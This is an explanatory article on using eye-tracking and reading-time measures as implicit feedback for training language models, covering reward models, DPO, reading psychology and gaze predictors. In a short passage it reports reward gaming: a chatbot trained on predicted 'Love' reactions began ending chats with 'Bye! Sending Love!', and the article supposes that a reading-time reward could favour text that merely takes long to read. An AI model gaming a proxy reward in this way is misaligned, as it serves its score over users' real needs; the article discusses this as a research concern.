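# Gaze, reading time and eye tracking as implicit reward for language models

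## Preference training and eye-tracking measures

Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. Psychologists have long used it to study reading, because readers' eyes stop on some words, skip others and sometimes turn back. Preference training is a stage in making a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After the model has learned from a large amount of text, developers adjust it using records of which of two responses people preferred. Since 2024 several research groups have combined the two. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added eye-tracking measures to the model that scores responses and reported accuracy gains of over 10% in predicting human preferences. Another model computed these measures from the text, without recording anyone's eyes. This raises the questions of whether gaze carries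 information about the quality of a response, and whether measures computed from text retain any of that information.

### How preference pairs train a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, usually by an annotator who compared them. A reward model is a neural network, trained on such pairs, that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single score. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. Developers take an existing language model and run the prompt and response through it as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The last layer produces a long list of numbers at the final token, and a set of learned weights combines them into the score.

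Annotators only compare, so nobody can give the reward model the correct score for a response. The bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item wins against another. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the responses and r for the score:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

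Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first response scores 1.2 and the second 0.4, the chance that a person prefers the first is σ(1.2 − 0.4) = σ(0.8), or about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. A reward score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

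Training adjusts the network's weights so that the recorded choices become probable. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and training minimises its average over all pairs. In the example the loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.17 if the annotator chose the second. The second case also produces a correction more than twice as strong (the slope of the loss is 0.69 rather than 0.31), so choices that contradict the current scores change the model most. The standard test is preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher; chance is 50%. Accuracy ignores the margin. A pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 counts no more than a pair with 0.41 and 0.40.

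Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotator. The language model in training, or policy, writes responses to a stock of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes the tokens that led to high scores more probable. The score arrives only once, at the end of the response, so a further network, the value model, estimates along the way how much reward is still to come. There is a danger in all this: the policy can drift into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

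E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and responses, π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, KL measures how far apart their probabilities lie, and β sets the price of that distance.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed in the same paper, trains on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It rests on a known result: the policy that maximises the expression above gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Solving that equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and the loss for a pair becomes

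loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3, both relative to the reference model, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.8. The implied chance that a person prefers the chosen response is again 69%. Each update pushes the two probabilities further apart, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

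A reward model can take gaze measures as an extra input alongside the text. The DPO loss has no input for them, so gaze can only affect training through the preference data or the weighting of the loss. For example, gaze measures can be used to decide which response is labeled as chosen.

### Why researchers want implicit feedback

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records while a person uses a text, rather than a rating or choice the person is asked to give. One argument for it is the cost of human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook since updated, puts one human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on a large preference dataset, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with 10 seconds to 5 minutes of an annotator's time. Even the lower range adds up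 over hundreds of thousands of pairs. But cost alone is a weak argument for eye tracking, because developers can get labels from another language model for less than a cent each, by the textbook's estimate. Its rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but more bias, so a cheap signal that still comes from people would be worth having.

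Users of deployed chatbots could give explicit feedback, but few do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta found that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, state that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback and that those who do tend to hold extreme opinions. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) repeat that figure in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, citing *DRIFT*, which presents it as a premise and not a measurement. Han and colleagues' count is stronger evidence, although it covers one reaction in one product and counts messages, not people.

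Users' follow-up messages are another possible source of feedback. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that only 1% were positive. Complaints are more common. In the WildFeedback dataset, which Wang and colleagues used, automatic labels mark about 12% of conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction, which leaves most conversations with neither label. Search engines solved the same problem by using clicks, but Chang and colleagues point out that a chatbot's response often contains nothing to click on. Users do have to read the response, though, so their gaze could provide feedback.

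The remaining argument, which seems the best of the three, is that a label doesn't record how the annotator reached it. An annotator who reads both responses twice and hesitates produces the same label as one who glances at the first line of each. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) object that most language datasets keep the final label and discard the process behind it, including which passages the annotator reread or skimmed. A record of reading might separate confident choices from doubtful ones, or show which sentence decided the choice. Cheap machine labels cannot replace this record, since no person read the responses.

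Implicit signals can be biased too. Chang and colleagues found that people distribute their attention differently over responses on the left and right of the screen, a difference unrelated to quality. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that eye tracking, unlike explicit feedback, does not suffer from human biases. Any stand-in for satisfaction can also fail once a model is trained to maximize it. When Han and colleagues put too much weight on predicted Love reactions, their model began to close conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". A reward for long reading times could similarly produce text that merely takes long to read.

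### Eye movements and the five word-level measures

A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, typically for about a quarter of a second in reading. A saccade is the rapid jump from one fixation to the next. A regression is a saccade back to earlier text. The scanpath is the sequence of fixations.

Most of the preference experiments reduce the scanpath to a few numbers per word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list five, the same five that research teams had competed to predict in a 2021 contest, the CMCL shared task:

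- First fixation duration (FFD) is the length of the first fixation on the word.
- Go-past time is the time from the first fixation on the word until the eye moves past it to the right, including any time spent back on earlier words. Papers abbreviate it to GPT, which has nothing to do with the language models of that name.
- Total reading time (TRT) is the sum of all fixations on the word, whenever they occur.
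- Number of fixations (nFix) is the count of those fixations.
- Proportion of readers (fixProp) is the number of people who fixated the word divided by the number who read the text, as *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior* (2021) defines it.

In an invented example, someone reads "The short answer omits the date" with six fixations: "short" for 200 milliseconds, "answer" for 240, "omits" for 260, back to "answer" for 180, "omits" again for 150, and "date" for 220. The reader makes five saccades, one of them a regression, and skips both instances of "the". For the last column, suppose that three other people read the sentence too.

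| Word | First fixation (ms) | Go-past time (ms) | Total reading time (ms) | Number of fixations | Proportion of four readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| short | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0.75 |
| answer | 240 | 240 | 420 | 2 | 1.00 |
| omits | 260 | 590 | 410 | 2 | 1.00 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| date | 220 | 220 | 220 | 1 | 0.75 |

"Answer" and "omits" have almost the same total reading time, but the go-past time of "omits" is more than twice that of "answer" because it includes the regression, the 180 milliseconds that the reader spent back on "answer" (260 + 180 + 150 = 590). The return visit counts toward the total reading time of "answer" but not toward its go-past time, because the eye had already moved past the word. These measures do not explain why the reader went back, because a long reading time can come from difficulty as easily as from interest.

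Definitions differ slightly between papers, enough to make a careless comparison misleading. *LAST at CMCL 2021 Shared Task* (2021) defines go-past time as a sum of fixation durations, while *TorontoCL at CMCL 2021 Shared Task* (2021) defines it as elapsed time, which would also include the saccades. The treatment of skipped words matters more. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) counts them as zeros in its averages. This makes the mean total reading time in the example 208 milliseconds per word, compared with 313 over the four fixated words alone. The contest organisers averaged each measure over 18 people, which removed the differences between readers, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 100, so the contest data are not in milliseconds.

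### Recorded gaze, predicted gaze and the recording device

Recorded gaze comes from a person who read the text in question, while predicted gaze, which some papers call synthetic, comes from a model trained on other people's recordings to estimate the measures for any text. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues give practical reasons for using predictions: precise equipment is expensive, gaze data raise privacy concerns, and a finished system usually has no eye tracker pointed at its user. But these predictions depend only on the text. They are the same whether the reader loved the response or gave up on it, so by the definition above they are not anyone's feedback on that response. If they improve a reward model, the reason must be something general about how people read.

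Eye-tracking recordings differ greatly in precision. A laboratory eye tracker uses dedicated hardware, and participants must come to the lab, but it can follow the small eye movements of reading closely enough to assign fixations to single words, which all five measures require.

Webcams make it possible to track people's gaze at home, but they lose much of that detail. Chang and colleagues used WebGazer, which estimates gaze position from webcam video after each user calibrates it. They set a minimum accuracy of 70%, enlarged the text and line spacing, and logged a position about every 0.1 seconds. At that rate an ordinary fixation yields two or three samples, too few to tell a first fixation of 200 milliseconds from one of 260. They also smoothed their time-based features over a full second, about the length of four fixations. De Langis and colleagues consider the frame rate and calibration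 of webcams typically unsuitable for reading research. That is hard to dispute for word-level measures, but Chang and colleagues mostly wanted coarser measures, such as how long a person spent on each response and how far into it they got.

Mouse tracking can substitute for eye tracking in two ways. De Langis and colleagues blur the whole text and let the pointer uncover it, so readers must move the mouse along the words. The software logs when the pointer enters and leaves each stretch of characters, adds up the time per word, and drops stops shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than 4 seconds. This records exactly which word was under the pointer, but moving a mouse through blurred text differs from ordinary reading. Chang and colleagues instead log the pointer on a normal page. This records the pointer's position just as exactly and requires nothing extra of the user, but a person can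 read a short response from start to finish without moving the mouse.

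## What fixations and reading times indicate

An eye tracker records where a reader looks and for how long. Using this data as feedback on a text requires an assumption about what readers think while their eyes rest on a word. Psychologists have argued over that assumption since 1980. They have also tried to infer from gaze how well readers understood a text, how good they thought it was, and which of two things a person would choose.

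### The eye-mind assumption and its limits

Just and Carpenter (1980), in *A Theory of Reading*, proposed that readers process only the word they are fixating (the eye-mind assumption) and do all the work they can on it before moving on (the immediacy assumption). If both were true, the time spent on a word would equal the time needed to process it, and fixation durations would measure effort word by word.

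Just and Carpenter's evidence came from 14 students who read 15 short passages from the science and technology pages of *Newsweek* and *Time*. They averaged the students' time on each word and regressed it on properties of the words. *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, a critique by Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), reports that these properties accounted for 72% of the variance, and that reading time rose by 52 milliseconds for each extra syllable and 53 for each log unit of rarity. *Real Reading Behavior*, a shorter account of the same data by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, adds that a period added about 73 milliseconds, and that students spent longer on topics and definitions than on less important material. So even in the founding data, a long reading time could reflect the importance of the material rather than its difficulty.

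Skipped words are the clearest exception to the eye-mind assumption. Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded 360 native English speakers reading *Guardian* articles for *OneStop*, the largest dataset of its kind. In ordinary reading, participants skipped 55% of the words on the first pass and never fixated 36% at all. Just and Carpenter's method gives skipped words a processing time of zero. But Kliegl and colleagues point out that readers skip "the" more often than three-letter verbs, which they could hardly do without picking up something about a word before reaching it.

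Readers preview upcoming words a short way beyond the fixated word, within what psychologists call the perceptual span, so they spend part of their time on one word processing the next. Experimenters can block this preview by showing a wrong word or random letters until the eye arrives. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) write in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* that blocking the preview removes the effect of predictability on first fixations but not on go-past time.

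Readers also often move on before they have finished processing a word, which slows them on the next one. Psychologists call this spillover and usually control for it by including the previous word's properties in the regression. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) identified the layer in language models around which the prediction of each word settles. In data pooled over eight reading corpora, people read words whose predictions settled in later layers more slowly than equally surprising words, and they were also slower on the next word. The added predictive power was small, about a third of what a measure of uncertainty about the upcoming word adds, and it varied between corpora. Spillover is a problem for methods that reward single words, because a word may be read slowly due to difficulty with the one before it.

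Sometimes the reader isn't processing any word. *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, 2010) had four people read *Sense and Sensibility* and report when they caught their minds wandering. Before those moments, their fixations were longer and less affected by word length and frequency. Long fixations can therefore come from a bored reader as well as an absorbed one.

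Kliegl and colleagues had a statistical objection as well, which seems to me underrated by later users of averaged gaze data.

Long words take up more space, so even random fixations would land on them more often. Kliegl simulated this by scattering fixations over a text semi-randomly, using only the saccade lengths of real readers, and long words still received more fixation time. Averaging over more simulated readers strengthened this artefact, raising the correlation between word length and time from 0.47 with two readers to 0.77 with eight. The 2021 contest data are also averages, so part of their length effect may be unrelated to thinking.

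### Word length, frequency and surprisal

Length, frequency and surprisal are the standard predictors of how long people spend on a word. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, and researchers now take that probability from a language model. Berzak and colleagues estimated the three effects together, using surprisal from GPT-2, a small 2019 model. They left out skipped words and controlled for the previous word. In their table, gaze duration is the time from when the eyes first enter a word to when they first leave it.

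| Change in the word | First fixation duration (ms) | Gaze duration (ms) | Total reading time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more letter | −0.5 | +3.5 | +12.7 |
| One log unit rarer | +1.0 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| One more unit of surprisal | +1.2 | +2.3 | +6.7 |
| Average word | 195 | 213 | 302 |

Making a word a hundred times less probable raises its surprisal by 4.6 units with natural logarithms, or 6.6 in base 2. This adds between 31 and 45 milliseconds to total reading time, about as much as three extra letters do. The same change adds only 6 to 8 milliseconds to the first fixation, so first fixation duration carries very little information about any of these properties. The effect sizes also depend on the material. In GECO, for which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel, each extra letter added 8.6 milliseconds to total reading time and each unit of surprisal added 3.0.

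Researchers have disagreed about the shape of the surprisal effect. One account, set out in the review *Prediction in reading*, is that reading time falls in proportion to a word's probability, so a word with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing takes barely longer to read than one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The other is that each tenfold drop in probability adds the same amount of reading time, however unlikely the word already is. Shain and colleagues compared the two on six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points, and the second fitted held-out data better. An even steeper curve fitted better with some datasets and larger language models, but not consistently.

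Shain and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, even though GPT-3 has over 1,000 times as many parameters and is much better at predicting text. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen some of the test passages in training, which would make its surprisal values too low. Whatever the reason, a stronger language model does not necessarily give a better estimate of what surprises a person.

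*To Words and Beyond* (Clark, Arriaga and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which these three properties together explained 60% to 80% of the variance in gaze duration. In a corpus where people uncovered one word at a time by pressing a key, the same properties explained 8%. These results vary too widely to support a single figure. A computer can calculate the part of reading time that these properties explain from the text alone, and anything specific to one reader's reaction has to lie in the remainder.

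The effects also vary with the reader and the task. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* reports a reading-time difference of about 118 milliseconds between the least and the most surprising words in its materials, and a smaller surprisal effect when participants did a memory task while reading. In *Oral reading promotes predictive processing in Chinese sentence reading*, predictability changed gaze duration by 35 milliseconds when people read aloud and by 2 milliseconds when they read silently. *On forward inferences of fast and slow readers* reports that a word's predictability affected the first fixations of slow readers but had no reliable effect on those of fast readers. The same duration can therefore mean different things for two people, or for one person on two occasions.

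### Text quality and comprehension

The closest forerunner of gaze-based reward is *Eyes are the Windows to the Soul* (Mathias, Kanojia and colleagues, 2018), in which 20 people read 30 essay-like texts of about 200 words each, taken from Wikipedia, Simple English Wikipedia and news articles. The researchers had removed sentences and paragraphs from many of the texts, partly so that the set would include some bad ones. After each text, the reader answered two comprehension questions and scored its organization, coherence and cohesion from 1 to 4. The sum of the three scores, minus 2, gave a quality rating from 1 to 10.

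A small neural network then predicted each rating from features of the text, from 11 gaze features, or from both. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large misses more than small ones. For overall quality, text features alone reached 0.230, gaze alone 0.304, and both together 0.552. The texts with the lowest scores had the most fixations and the longest ones. Gaze predicted ratings better when the reader had answered both comprehension questions correctly.

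Gaze features may have achieved these strong results by identifying the reader rather than by measuring the quality of the text. Mathias and colleagues split the 600 readings 70/30 and balanced the scores across the two parts, but they describe no step to keep any reader or text out of the training part. All 20 readings of a text share the same text features, so those features cannot predict that one reader gave it an 8 and another a 5. Gaze features can, if only because they help identify the reader and some readers are lenient markers. The results also vary widely, with gaze alone scoring 0.624 for readers with full understanding and 0.476 for those with partial understanding, but only 0.304 on the whole set. Showing that gaze measures quality would require a test on new readers and new texts.

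Comprehension offers a firmer test because a question has a right answer. *Eye fixations predict reading comprehension* (1990) selected highly skilled and less skilled students and found that fixation duration distinguished the two groups. Choosing students from the two ends of the scale makes a difference easier to find, and the result concerns a person's general skill rather than whether they understood a particular text.

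Berzak and colleagues found no relation between reading speed and comprehension across participants (R = 0.001). They also gave half of the participants each question before the paragraph and the other half only afterwards. Participants who saw the question first knew what they were looking for, so they spent less time on the articles (23.1 minutes versus 28.9) and answered more questions correctly (86.9% versus 81.2%).

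In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) used the OneStop recordings for a harder problem, predicting whether a reader would answer a particular question correctly from their eye movements over one paragraph. Raw accuracy is misleading here because a program that always guesses "correct" would be right 81% of the time in ordinary reading. A fairer measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which puts chance at 50%. Shubi and colleagues tested their models on new readers, new texts and both at once, and compared them with models that had only the text. Eye movements improved predictions in some cases, usually by a small margin. Since this study had good laboratory recordings and a clear target, its results suggest that inferring something as vague as satisfaction from gaze would be difficult.

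### Display time as a sign of relevance

Information scientists had meanwhile tried a much cruder measure, how long a document stays on the screen. In *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval*, Morita and Shinoda (1994) followed eight people for six weeks as they read Usenet discussion groups and rated how interesting each article was. People spent longer on articles they found interesting, and an article's length had little effect on reading time. In a filtering simulation, treating every article read for more than 20 seconds as interesting worked better than using the readers' explicit ratings.

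Kelly and Belkin (2004) tested this more realistically in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*. They logged seven people's online information seeking for 14 weeks, had them describe their tasks, and asked them how useful the documents were. Display time had no general relationship with usefulness, and it differed significantly between tasks and between people. For example, someone checking a train time may close the most useful page within seconds, while someone researching a thesis may leave a useless page open while away at lunch.

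Eye tracking would at least exclude time spent away from the screen, but it would not remove the effect of the task, and Morita and Shinoda's result probably depended on theirs. Their readers were only browsing news and could leave an article whenever it bored them. The participants of Mathias and colleagues had to finish every text and then answer questions about it. This may be why Morita and Shinoda found longer reading times for interesting articles, while Mathias and colleagues found them for badly written texts. Reading time partly measures willingness to continue when people are free to stop, but it mostly measures effort when they must finish. Chatbot users are free to stop, whereas paid annotators are supposed to read both responses.

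### Looking longer at the option one chooses

Preference training concerns choices between two responses, so research on gaze during choice looks more relevant. In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (Shimojo, Simion and colleagues, 2003), people looked at pairs of faces and judged which was more attractive. They divided their gaze evenly at first, then shifted it steadily toward the face they later chose. The shift was weaker when they judged which face was rounder.

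Shimojo and colleagues then tested whether looking at a face makes people like it, by controlling where and for how long they looked. Two faces appeared in turn on opposite sides, one for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300, so that people had to move their eyes to each. After six or more rounds, about 59% preferred the face they had seen for longer. The bias disappeared when both faces appeared in the centre and people could keep their eyes still.

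Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, turned the idea into a model and fitted it to 39 people's choices between snacks. A person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. With v for the value of each snack, the average change at each moment is proportional to

v(A) − θ · v(B) while the person looks at A

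θ · v(A) − v(B) while the person looks at B

where a positive change favours A. The best fit had θ at about 0.3, which means that the snack outside the person's gaze counts for less than a third of its value. Suppose A is worth 5 and B is worth 4. Evidence moves toward A at a rate of 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 during looks at A, and toward B at 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 during looks at B. B becomes the likelier choice, although it is worth less, once it gets more than about 60% of the looking time.

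The model treats where people look as independent of how much they value the snacks. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) dispute this in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*. In their model, people look toward options that currently seem good but uncertain, so gaze partly follows an emerging preference. Gaze can also influence preference at the same time, as Shimojo and colleagues state in their paper's title. The forced-looking experiment is hard to explain without some influence of gaze on choice, but that influence was modest, and the faces were already close in attractiveness.

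Gaze is a usable sign of preference if looking follows preference, but if looking causes preference, a layout that draws the eye to one response can lead the reader to choose it, and the gaze data will then seem to confirm that choice. Unlike faces and snacks, text also takes time to read, so the longer of two responses attracts more gaze before the reader has formed an opinion. Researchers can learn how much of the gaze bias found with faces and snacks carries over to text only by recording people as they compare model responses.

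*Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention* (Armel, Beaumel and Rangel, 2008) found that longer exposure made people more likely to choose an appealing item and less likely to choose an unpleasant one. Attention seems to strengthen whatever reaction the item provokes.

### The problem of sign

A reward needs a direction, and reading time does not come with one. Take an invented user who asks a chatbot how to store cooked rice and gets two responses of 15 words each:

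- Response A: "Put the rice in the fridge within an hour and eat it within a day."
- Response B: "Cool the rice within an hour, because Bacillus cereus spores survive boiling and multiply quickly."

Suppose the user spends 3.00 seconds reading A and 4.65 seconds reading B. One reward is the reading time per word in units of 100 milliseconds, and the other is its negative.

| Response | Time per word (ms) | Reward that rises with time | Reward that falls with time |
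|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 310 | 3.1 | −3.1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first reward implies a 75% chance that the user prefers B, since σ(3.1 − 2.0) = σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75. The second implies a 25% chance, even though the recording is the same.

The extra 110 milliseconds per word could have several causes. "Bacillus cereus" is long and rare, so the user may have stumbled over it and wished for plainer advice, or may have found the explanation interesting. Someone who doubted that anything survives boiling would also slow down, as would a careful cook who believed it and wanted to remember the name. Interest or careful reading would be evidence for B, while difficulty or doubt would be evidence for A. Dividing reading time by the number of words, as here, keeps a reward from favouring long responses, but it cannot separate these causes.

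A reward model that receives gaze measures as an input, along with preference pairs, can learn from the preference labels whether long reading times go with chosen or rejected responses. With enough data, it can also learn that the direction depends on the kind of prompt. But if the direction varies with the reader's purpose, which the text does not reveal, the opposite cases will tend to cancel out. When developers use gaze to decide which response counts as chosen, they have no labels to learn from and must decide for themselves whether longer times count for or against a response.

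## Predicting gaze from text

Using gaze in preference training requires gaze data for every response in the training set, but recordings cover very little text. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) combined four English eye-tracking corpora, which totaled 96,433 words. A set of 10,000 preference pairs with 200-word responses contains four million words.

A further difficulty is that a finished system needs gaze data for texts nobody has read yet. *Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a language model to summarise a text. Gaze data could indicate which passages matter, but nobody has recorded a person reading that text, and the user presumably wants the summary to avoid reading it. Some groups therefore use recordings only during training, where the language model learns to predict gaze as a side task.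 Other groups use predicted gaze, as do the later reward models.

Psychologists have long simulated reading, mainly to test theories. In the E-Z Reader model, attention moves one word at a time, and the eye prepares to leave a word once the reader has begun to recognise it. In the SWIFT model, attention covers several words at once, and an internal timer triggers saccades. Difficult words slow the timer. Both models have few adjustable parameters so that experiments can refute them. Deng and colleagues argue that this limits how well the models adapt to new readers, texts and tasks. Neural networks adapt more easily, but it is harder to tell what they have learned.

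### Two predictors of word-level measures

*TorontoCL at CMCL 2021 Shared Task* describes the predictor that Bai Li and Frank Rudzicz built for the 2021 contest. They started from RoBERTa, a language model that turns each token into a long list of numbers reflecting its context. They added one linear layer, which predicts the five word-level measures as weighted sums of those numbers. When RoBERTa splits a word into several tokens, the layer uses only the first token's numbers. They trained all the model's weights to reduce the squared error, summed over the five measures.

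The contest supplied 800 training sentences from ZuCo, a corpus of Wikipedia sentences and film reviews. This is very little for a neural network, and Li and Rudzicz needed 100 to 150 passes over the data instead of the usual two to four. They also tried training first on Provo, a corpus of gaze data from 84 people who read short passages totaling about 2,600 words. They averaged the Provo measures over readers and rescaled them to match the contest data.

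The table gives the mean absolute error on 200 sentences that Li and Rudzicz kept aside. Each measure runs from 0 to 100.

| Predictor | Number of fixations | First fixation duration | Go-past time | Total reading time | Proportion of readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the median | 7.21 | 1.16 | 3.55 | 2.73 | 21.18 | 7.17 |
| Four surface features | 4.44 | 0.72 | 2.73 | 1.73 | 12.08 | 4.34 |
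| RoBERTa, contest data only | 4.07 | 0.68 | 2.44 | 1.57 | 10.89 | 3.93 |
| RoBERTa, Provo first | 3.98 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 1.56 | 10.78 | 3.89 |

The error of 0.71 on a scale of 100 should be compared with 1.16, the error from always guessing the median. The predictor in the second row ignores context and uses only four features of the word: its length, its frequency, and whether it contains a capital letter or punctuation. Yet its average improvement over the median is 86% of that of RoBERTa with both corpora. For first fixation duration, RoBERTa with Provo is hardly better than the predictor that uses these four features.

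Li and Rudzicz submitted the average of ten copies of their network and came third of 13 teams, with an error of 3.93 on the contest's test sentences. The winning system, *LAST at CMCL 2021 Shared Task*, used decision trees with word-frequency lists, psychometric data and statistics on word pairs, and beat every deep-learning entry. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues later retrained Li and Rudzicz's RoBERTa predictor for their reward model. Much of the information the predictor supplies is probably word length and frequency in another form, which a language model can already get from the text.

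Huang and Hollenstein (2023) built the other predictor to help choose what a language model keeps in its cache, as described in *Long-Range Language Modeling with Selective Cache*. The cache stores the model's internal representations of earlier text and has limited room. One of their methods keeps the entries for tokens that people fixate longer, which requires an estimate of fixation time for every token.

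In the design that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe, each token first goes through the embedding layer of T5, another language model, which gives the token the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. A two-layer BiLSTM, a network that processes the text in both directions and carries information from one token to the next, then adds context. Finally, a small network with one hidden layer outputs a single measure, total reading time. The predictor has 17.5 million parameters, compared with 125 million for the RoBERTa predictor.

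Huang and Hollenstein trained the predictor on ZuCo, the Dundee corpus of newspaper text, and GECO, which is based on an Agatha Christie novel. Reading times differ between these corpora, so they divided each duration by the mean of its corpus. They then sorted the durations into bins of nearly equal size and trained the network on the bin numbers, so its output shows roughly how a token's reading time ranks among others, rather than a time in milliseconds. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suspect that this binning partly explains why the predictor worked better than the RoBERTa one in some of their reward models.

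The reported mean squared error is 4.02, which corresponds to a typical error of about two bins. How large that is depends on the number of bins. There are probably at least eleven, because the three tokens of "astrophotography" get values between 10.2 and 11.5 in an example from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues. The test data were a random quarter of the whole, so the predictor had been trained on other parts of the same novel and newspapers. The two predictors' error figures do not show which is better, because one is an absolute error on a scale of 100 and the other is a squared error measured in bins.

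Some of the reward models receive inflated reading times. In training, Huang and Hollenstein gave nearly every token of a word the reading time of the whole word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues needed values for a different set of tokens, so they added up the values of each word's tokens and spread the sum over the new ones. For "astrophotography", the sum is 32.9, about three times the predicted value for the word. The inflation is greatest for long and rare words, because language models split these into the most tokens.

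### Generators of whole scanpaths

Word-level averages omit the order in which people looked at the words. Deng and colleagues point out that this loses information about regressions and repeated fixations. Several groups have therefore built generators that output a complete scanpath.

*Synthesizing Human Gaze Feedback for Improved NLP Performance* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2023) presents ScanTextGAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator takes random noise and a representation of the sentence from BERT, the earlier model that RoBERTa is based on. It outputs a scanpath, which is a sequence of words with a fixation duration for each. The discriminator learns to distinguish recorded scanpaths from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce scanpaths that the discriminator classifies as recorded. Training also penalises the generator directly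 for differences from the recorded scanpath. The recordings came from CELER, in which 365 people read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Khurana and colleagues compared scanpaths by the number of edits needed to turn one into another. On a scale where 0 means identical, generated scanpaths differed from recorded ones by 0.77, while two people's scanpaths differed by 0.69. The generator did better on fixation durations, where its similarity to recorded data was 0.73, compared with 0.70 between people. This result is less impressive than it sounds because they trained the generator to approximate the average of all participants, and an average is usually closer to each person than one person is to another.

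They then gave the scanpaths as extra input to classifiers for six language tasks. Two of these, sentiment and sarcasm detection, used 994 snippets from film reviews, tweets and quotation websites, with existing gaze recordings from seven readers. The other four come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests: sentiment again (SST), recognising paraphrases (MRPC), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and spotting duplicate questions (QQP). The first two columns show F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the rest show accuracy, all as percentages.

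| Scanpaths given to the classifier | Sentiment | Sarcasm | SST | MRPC | RTE | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 94.4 | 80.9 | 69.0 | 61.6 | 85.0 |
| Random noise | 79.9 | 94.0 | 80.6 | 66.2 | 58.0 | 84.9 |
| Recorded | 83.3 | 95.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Generated | 83.3 | 95.1 | 81.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 85.8 |
| Generated, tuned to the task | 84.8 | 95.3 | 82.7 | 70.1 | 62.9 | 86.5 |

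On the GLUE tasks, generated scanpaths added between 0.5 and 0.8 points. The only large gain was 4.9 points on the first sentiment task, and random noise accounted for 1.5 of those. The noise condition shows that a larger classifier is not enough to explain the gains. It cannot show that human gaze patterns produced them, however, because the generator also passes on information about the sentence from BERT.

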